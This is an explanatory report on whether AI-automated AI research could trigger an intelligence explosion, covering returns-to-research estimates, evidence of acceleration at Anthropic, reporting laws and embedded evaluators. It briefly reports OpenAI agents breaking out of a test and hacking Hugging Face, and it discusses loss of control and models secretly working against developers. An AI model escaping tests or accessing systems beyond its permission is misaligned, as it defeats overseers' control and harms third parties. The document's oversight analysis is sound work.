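# How a Society Could Respond to an Early Warning of an AI Intelligence Explosion

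## What is an intelligence explosion, and why does warning time matter?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea dates from the mid-1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but many who now write on the subject fear that it could cause human extinction.

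The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, now openly aim at AI research automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI already writes most of the code at these companies. Experts disagree about whether AI will take over the rest of the work and how that would affect the pace of progress.

### The software feedback loop

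Better AI can come from better chips or better software. Chips depend on factories that take years to build, but a developer can use a better algorithm in its own research almost as soon as someone finds it. Most analysis of a near-term explosion therefore considers only software and treats the stock of chips as fixed.

The loop begins when a developer assigns AI systems to its research, where they write code, run experiments and check results. The company then gets through more research each day than its human staff could manage, as if it had hired more people. This larger workforce finds better algorithms and training data, which the company uses to build a new model. The new model can do research tasks that its predecessor could not, or do the same tasks with less computing power ("compute"), so that the same chips run more copies of it. Either way, the workforce grows again, and the company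 sets it to work on the next model. All of this can happen through internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before the public has seen anything.

The AI research workforce could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier developers employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI systems are as good as expert human researchers and cost no more to run than present models, so it applies to the point when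 AI research is fully automated.

Older technologies also helped to improve themselves. Better chips, for example, run the software that designs better chips. But people did much of the other work, and their slow growth in numbers limited the pace of improvement. Full automation would remove that limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at the current rate of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

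### Diminishing returns and the 17-month estimate

Four factors slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed time. Researchers have studied diminishing returns the most. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and chip design, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work.

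Whether a fully automated loop overcomes this friction depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain r through doublings. If doubling the research input doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1; if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. In an automated loop, more efficient software also adds to the research workforce. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough workforce to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress keeps its pace, and if r is below 1, it slows.

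The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper turns this into a timetable. Let A stand for software quality and E for effective research labour. A standard equation from the economics of innovation then gives the speed of improvement:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour adds to the pace of progress. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months,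 roughly the recent pace. The growth rate increases tenfold after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Working through the same numbers step by step shows how unevenly the speed-up arrives.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Pace relative to the start |
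|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

For most of the first year, an intelligence explosion on this path would look like progress at twice the usual pace, which people in the industry might attribute to better tools or more money. Most of the acceleration would come in the last few months.

The 17-month estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The 90% credible intervals for r, the ranges in which the true value should lie with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes a loop that fades. The λ of 1.40 is also odd. Economists usually cap λ at 1, because doubling the number of researchers working in parallel should not more than double the pace. Keeping r the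 same and setting λ to 1 gives about 23 months, which is still fast.

Some known errors push the estimate up. The data come from years in which compute grew very quickly, so some gains attributed to research may have come from bigger machines. The equation was built for whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Other errors push the estimate down. Most estimates of r count only improvements to the first, largest stage of training and miss the gains that developers make afterwards. They also treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one, growing capability is worth more than the equation allows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used empirical evidence to reach a similar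 conclusion, that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

### Compute, data, stubborn tasks and fixed delays

The 17-month calculation leaves out compute and data, and compute may be the more serious omission. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) distinguish compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models, and any of these could run short. Ho and Whitfill show that if compute accounts for about two thirds of research progress and only the labour input grows, the effective r falls to a third of its estimated value. Their central estimates would then be below 1 in all three fields, too low for an explosion.

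Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether more research labour can substitute for more experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how each company changed its mix of staff and compute as researchers' pay rose relative to the price of compute. When they measured compute as raw processing, the two inputs replaced each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 leaves an explosion possible. When they measured compute as the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing. The 27 observations are too few to show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company in every year used a third as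 much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a middle case, using a formula in which labour and compute are only mild complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold, which would still allow the tenfold pace.

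Data poses a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The same method suits AI research, since an AI system can test a change and measure the result. It does not yet suit biology, because the feedback comes from slow and noisy experiments.

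Tasks that resist automation are a more familiar problem, because if people must still do one step in ten, that step soon limits the speed of the whole process. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that an explosion is still possible, provided the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both, because capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of compute over more tasks, and efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the work people must still do. The central estimates from recent data are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulated draws, a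 figure that Tadepalli declines to call a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws, so on this evidence tasks that resist automation are the smaller obstacle. The model does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments.

Some steps take time however many researchers are available. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop has a minimum length, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, as it can in the simplest equations, but it can still grow faster than any exponential. The delay casts doubt on the 17-month figure, whose ninth doubling lasts only about two weeks. To reach that pace, developers would need much shorter training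 runs, or large improvements to existing models that need no new run. If runs stayed slow but brought large gains, the jumps between models would be bigger, and Ord notes that bigger jumps take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable models do.

### What would arrive early

An intelligence explosion would bring the benefits of advanced AI, such as medical cures and new manufacturing methods, years or decades sooner. AI systems might also speed up research on AI safety. Delay would therefore cause harm, including the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved.

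An intelligence explosion would also bring dangers sooner. Change could come faster than society can adapt. For example, a virus could spread on its own before people had made, shipped and administered enough vaccine. People could lose control of AI systems as they did less of the research and lost the skill to check it, and a system with harmful aims could corrupt its successors. Checks on power could erode, because they work only while no company, state or branch of government can vastly out-think the others. Chan and colleagues, who describe all three dangers, add that even superhuman systems might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators, so the world outside the laboratory could change much more slowly than the software.

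### Why the timing of a warning matters

Governments usually move more slowly. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after years of negotiation, and entered into force in March 1970, so ratification alone took longer than the 17 months. A vaccine plant needs a site, equipment, trained staff and a licence before it can deliver a dose. Governments do act within weeks when an emergency is obvious to everyone, as in the spring of 2020, but they then rely heavily on existing powers and factories. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, and would come too late if work on them began only after the dangerous capabilities had arrived.

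A warning is evidence that an explosion may be starting, and it is worth more the earlier it comes. But early evidence is likely to be a weak signal, meaning one that ordinary AI progress would also be likely to produce. A strong signal is evidence that ordinary progress would be unlikely to produce, such as an independently confirmed speed-up of research output caused by AI. By the time it appears, much of the 17 months may have gone. Whoever raises an alarm (a public or official declaration that action is needed) has to choose a moment between the weak signal and the strong one. They can err by acting when no explosion is coming (a false alarm) or by failing to act when one is (a missed alarm).

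In an interview recorded by 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Rob Wiblin asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher and grantmaker in AI safety, what we would do with an early warning of an intelligence explosion. Cotra would direct AI labour towards protecting society. She said that progress people had expected over ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months, and that the world could pass very quickly through the period when AI systems are useful but not yet so dangerous.

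## What evidence would show that one is starting, and what does it show now?

Researchers can look for the start of an intelligence explosion in six kinds of evidence, listed here from early and weak to late and strong: benchmark scores, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, the share of code that AI writes, the share of changes that AI both writes and reviews, controlled trials of researchers' speed, and measured research output. The list moves from measures of what AI could do for research to measures of what it has already done. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics of this sort and recommends using several at once, because none tracks automation or its effects perfectly.

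### Benchmark scores and task length

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On the benchmarks closest to AI research, models fix software bugs, run machine-learning experiments or reproduce the results of published papers. Rising scores show that AI is getting better at such tasks. But they can't alone show that an intelligence explosion is starting, because scores also rose year after year when people did almost all of the research.

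High scores are also a poor guide to real research, where goals are vaguer, the work takes longer and projects depend on one another. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that most benchmarks test software engineering and don't test how well a model chooses research ideas. Questions from public sources can leak into training data, and results depend on the tools and instructions that a tester gives the model. Companies can exploit these weaknesses and leave out results they dislike if they want a good score. They can also keep their best model and its scores private if they want to look slower.

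Benchmarks also saturate, which means that models get nearly everything right and the score has little room left to rise. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce published results about 20% of the time on one test, and fifteen months later they had saturated it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. After that, the score would look the same whether progress had doubled or stopped. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that harder benchmarks would replace the current ones and then saturate too. She did not think that scores alone would lead anyone to sound an alarm. Even a perfect result on the benchmarks of the time would not have convinced her that an AI system could threaten the world.

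METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures ability in human working time. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" had reached about 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). For the next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the longest task in the set at 30 hours. Ordinary progress would produce a steady rise in time horizons, so a lasting upward bend in the trend would be more informative, but METR's present tasks are too short to reveal one. METR runs these tests itself,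 which leaves companies less room to exaggerate their models' abilities, although they still control which unreleased models it can test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is slower to saturate. The best score on this index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. Automation of AI research cannot explain much of it, because as late as January 2025 AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. Progress on the index has nearly doubled in pace once already with little help from such automation, so a second doubling would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

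### Who writes and reviews the code

By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. At Google, it wrote half of all new code. These shares measure how widely staff use AI, and any software firm with good coding tools could report similar ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a guess that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to write large amounts of low-value code. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that the code is generally sloppier and that often nobody fully understands how it works. A company can also raise its figure by counting lines instead of finished work. Cotra noted that companies quote such numbers partly to brag.

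According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in code output, but called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated the speed-up this rise would imply if the new code were as good as the old and researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. A standard economic formula, which treats code and other work as partial substitutes, gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.83. A more general formula gives 2.75 to 2.91, or 2.33 to 2.66 if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code. These figures would be higher if AI also helped with other kinds of work, and lower if AI-written code were padded.

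Cotra would rather know what share of changes to a company's code AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Very fast progress requires a company to hand over reviewing to AI as well as writing. Human review was the bottleneck at Anthropic in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A rising share of AI review would show that a company was removing this limit, but it could also mean that the company had grown careless or wanted to save money, while its research went no faster. The number is easy to distort because a person who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as a reviewer. A company could detect this by tracking how much time its researchers spend on oversight and how many defects get past them, two of the metrics in the paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues.

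The closest public measure is an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Its scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved in a task, to AL5, where no human is. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Chan, Winter and colleagues put the starting point at 1% in March. Both figures can be right if the rise began in the spring. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

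Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating. Those models may overrate Claude's contribution. Anthropic also decides how to divide the work into tasks and how much weight each task gets. Ordinary progress could also produce a steep rise in the index. Once a model is reliable enough to work alone for an afternoon, staff may hand over many tasks within weeks. The easy tasks go first, so a model that leads 26% of the work may produce less than 26% of the progress.

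OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Neither company has proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits on automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

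### How much faster researchers work

A controlled trial measures the effect of AI directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. In 2025, METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but METR could not finish its follow-up trial. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they refused to join the group working without it. Such trials therefore become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. Cotra suggested that companies give each new model to some teams before others and compare the teams' output, so that nobody has to give up AI altogether.

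Even a well-run trial that showed a large gain would prove only that AI is a good tool. Staff who finish each task in half the time may still have to wait for experiments, and the company's models may improve no faster. The result also depends on which tasks and people the company picks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to hide results in either direction. A finding that people working with AI do far better than AI alone would undermine the company's marketing of AI agents, while if AI does better alone, the public may fear for its jobs or for its control of the technology.

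Companies without trial results rely on asking their staff how much AI helps. In an Anthropic survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. By October 2026, informal Slack polls of people using the company's most capable internal model gave an average of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the whole company's. An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer in a survey for its February risk report. METR asked for larger samples, so that one answer would matter less.

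Nobody knows how to convert such figures into a pace of progress, either. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it would take about a fivefold gain. If the pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a true twelvefold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's. Even an accurate survey would therefore not show how much progress had sped up.

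### Measured research output

Cotra called observed productivity "a very late but also very clear signal", and said that a company that sees itself making discoveries faster than before should definitely sound the alarm. The signal is clear because nobody has to guess how test scores or lines of code translate into progress, but late because the AI systems responsible are already improving their successors inside the company. One way to measure output is to track how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If AI were speeding up the research, this yearly reduction should become much larger and stay that way.

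The 2024 acceleration showed that a speed-up can be clear while its cause is not. An intelligence explosion would raise output, but so can a new training method or a larger supply of chips. Companies also have motives to hide their rate of discovery. Cotra said that a fast rate attracts imitators, while a slow one embarrasses the company in front of its investors.

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or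 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons why METR's figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

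Other estimates for Anthropic in 2026 were mostly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, gives the figure from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Document | Estimated speed-up |
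|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August, public version | Less than 2 |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5, with no sustained doubling |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi notes that based on released models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that almost nobody outside Anthropic can test.

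Anthropic's August risk report shows how much room a company has in describing a measurement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has since crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

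Anthropic had the right to redact the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment on the question of cause, where there is the least public evidence. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

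### Reasons to doubt that a loop has started

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain one. Chan, Winter and colleagues draw on that work and agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold needed, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. METR's finding is consistent with this, since staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and does little of it entirely alone. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

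When AI has worked alone, the results have been mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI agents have found better solutions than human researchers to one problem in AI safety, and an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. So far, AI seems to do better at well-defined problems than at judging which questions and answers are worthwhile, so this judgment may be one of the tasks that are hard to automate.

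In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks. This fits Epoch AI's warning that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Anthropic's index also fails to capture progress on such tasks. AI experiments often give quick, measurable results, but there is no similar measure of how well someone chooses which experiments to run.

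In May, Todd offered a simpler explanation for the apparent acceleration. Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute that the company could not keep increasing. METR's assessment weakens this explanation, since it covers several later models and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also saw no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that forecast, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

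### How strong is the present evidence?

The evidence as of November 2026 is between weak and strong. Benchmark scores, time horizons and the share of AI-written code are weak signals, because steady progress with good tools would also produce them. The rise in AI-led work at Anthropic is somewhat stronger evidence because it happened so quickly, but the company used its own models to rate the work.

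METR's assessment comes closest to a strong signal. Outside examiners saw internal data, ruled out one important ordinary cause and found a larger speed-up than many informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had forecast a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi. But the assessment covers only one company and relies on an index of easily checked tasks, and most of the evidence about what caused the speed-up is secret. The pace also nearly doubled in 2024 with little help from AI, so ordinary progress could plausibly produce another doubling.

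Proof that AI caused the doubling would make the signal much stronger, but it would not show that an explosion had begun. A good tool can double the pace of research once, whereas in an explosion the pace keeps rising. If a second outside assessment in 2027 found progress at three or four times the old rate, and neither faster growth in compute nor a new training method explained it, that would be a strong signal. If progress were still at about twice the old rate, a one-off gain would be the more likely explanation.

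## Who would see the evidence first, and who could sound an alarm?

The staff of a frontier developer would see an intelligence explosion first, because it would begin in their own research. Chan and colleagues point out that a company uses its new systems internally before releasing them, so it could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Customers report faults in released models and rivals test them, but neither happens while a model is used only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them.

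Anthropic's 2026 models show how a developer can see evidence before the public does. METR assessed three recent models that the public has not seen. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

Competition normally pushes a company to release its best model, but a company with a large lead can hold it back. Ajeya Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the leading company keeps its strongest systems to itself and sells products only slightly better than its rivals'. Secrecy then protects the lead, since competitors don't know what to copy and officials see no reason to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on their own automation, which helps them attract investors and staff. That motive would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, just when outsiders would most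 need the information.

### How news of Anthropic's speed-up got out

Before an official can act on a measurement from inside a company, someone has to take it, managers have to report it, and an outsider has to check it and pass it on. The news from Anthropic took about 13 months to reach the public in a form that outsiders had checked.

The speed-up began around October 2025. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration. Anthropic published its next report in August, and METR did not publish its own assessment until 5 November.

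The clearest official statement so far that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research came later, in a document for investors. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed this threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects of its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications.

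Some of the 13 months was unavoidable, because nobody can tell a new trend from a single good model until several more have appeared. But a delay this long would be harmful in an explosion. On the 17-month path described earlier, if the public learned of the explosion 13 months after full automation, progress would already be about three times as fast as at the start, and about four months later it would be ten times as fast.

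### What companies must report by law

Two American states have passed laws that mention internal deployment. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of those internal risks. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models accompanies the AI Act.

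| Law | Internal deployment | What officials receive | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered, but "extensive" internal use has no definition | Quarterly summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | Quarterly summaries and a registration every two years, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
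| EU AI Act and code | Probably covered once a company puts a model to work for its own use | A general description of safety procedures, with detailed reports due when a model goes on the market | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |

None of these laws requires a company to report how fast its research is progressing. Chan and colleagues write that the current rules either fail to cover AI research inside companies adequately or don't specify which indicators to report. A developer could send California an accurate summary on time every quarter without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed. The rules on incidents would not help either, because they apply when something goes wrong, and an intelligence explosion could begin with months of unusually successful research.

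Quarterly reports might also be too infrequent. In the last two months of the 17-month path, the pace of progress more than doubles, and all of that change could happen between two reports. Kwon and Casper describe a milder version of this problem. A company assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day and connects it to more tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company will not have had to disclose anything. The EU's code calls for a new assessment when a model changes materially, but the company again decides whether a change is material.

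Officials also have few ways to check what they receive. Both state laws require summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither sets up independent verification. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would have to know that a system exists before they could ask for it. The bill's ban on non-compliant systems would apply only when a system leaves the developer's hands. New York's register helps officials identify developers, but not the systems they run.

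Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern who would do the checking. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

Better reporting rules would not be hard to write. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of improvement in their algorithms, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. The spending figures would help economists estimate r. Cotra wants each company to publish its highest internal benchmark scores every three months, including those of unreleased models. Legislators would still have to decide which systems the rules cover. Kwon and Casper compare choosing systems by their function, such as whether the company relies on their work, with choosing those that take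 more than a fixed amount of computing power to run. The computing threshold is easier to verify but may not reflect how risky a system is.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a developer, could see what a quarterly summary leaves out. Until recently, outside testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development.

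In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators broad access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

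Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. METR's study of research speed, which began before the pledge, shows how much the terms matter. Anthropic made redactions, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

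OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access on terms described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo's team of six has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

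These are useful subjects, but none of the assessments described there measures how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. A doubling like Anthropic's could therefore happen at OpenAI without any embedded evaluator being responsible for detecting it. OpenAI did later release data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, which outsiders can use to judge the pace of progress.

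Critics also object to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

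Banking and nuclear power offer stronger models of oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks. These inspectors work for the government under powers set by law, whereas AI evaluators need the agreement of the company they examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes that large banks also get whole teams of resident examiners, and says that METR's six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He has a point about routine oversight, but a small team can still answer a single question, as METR's study of research speed showed.

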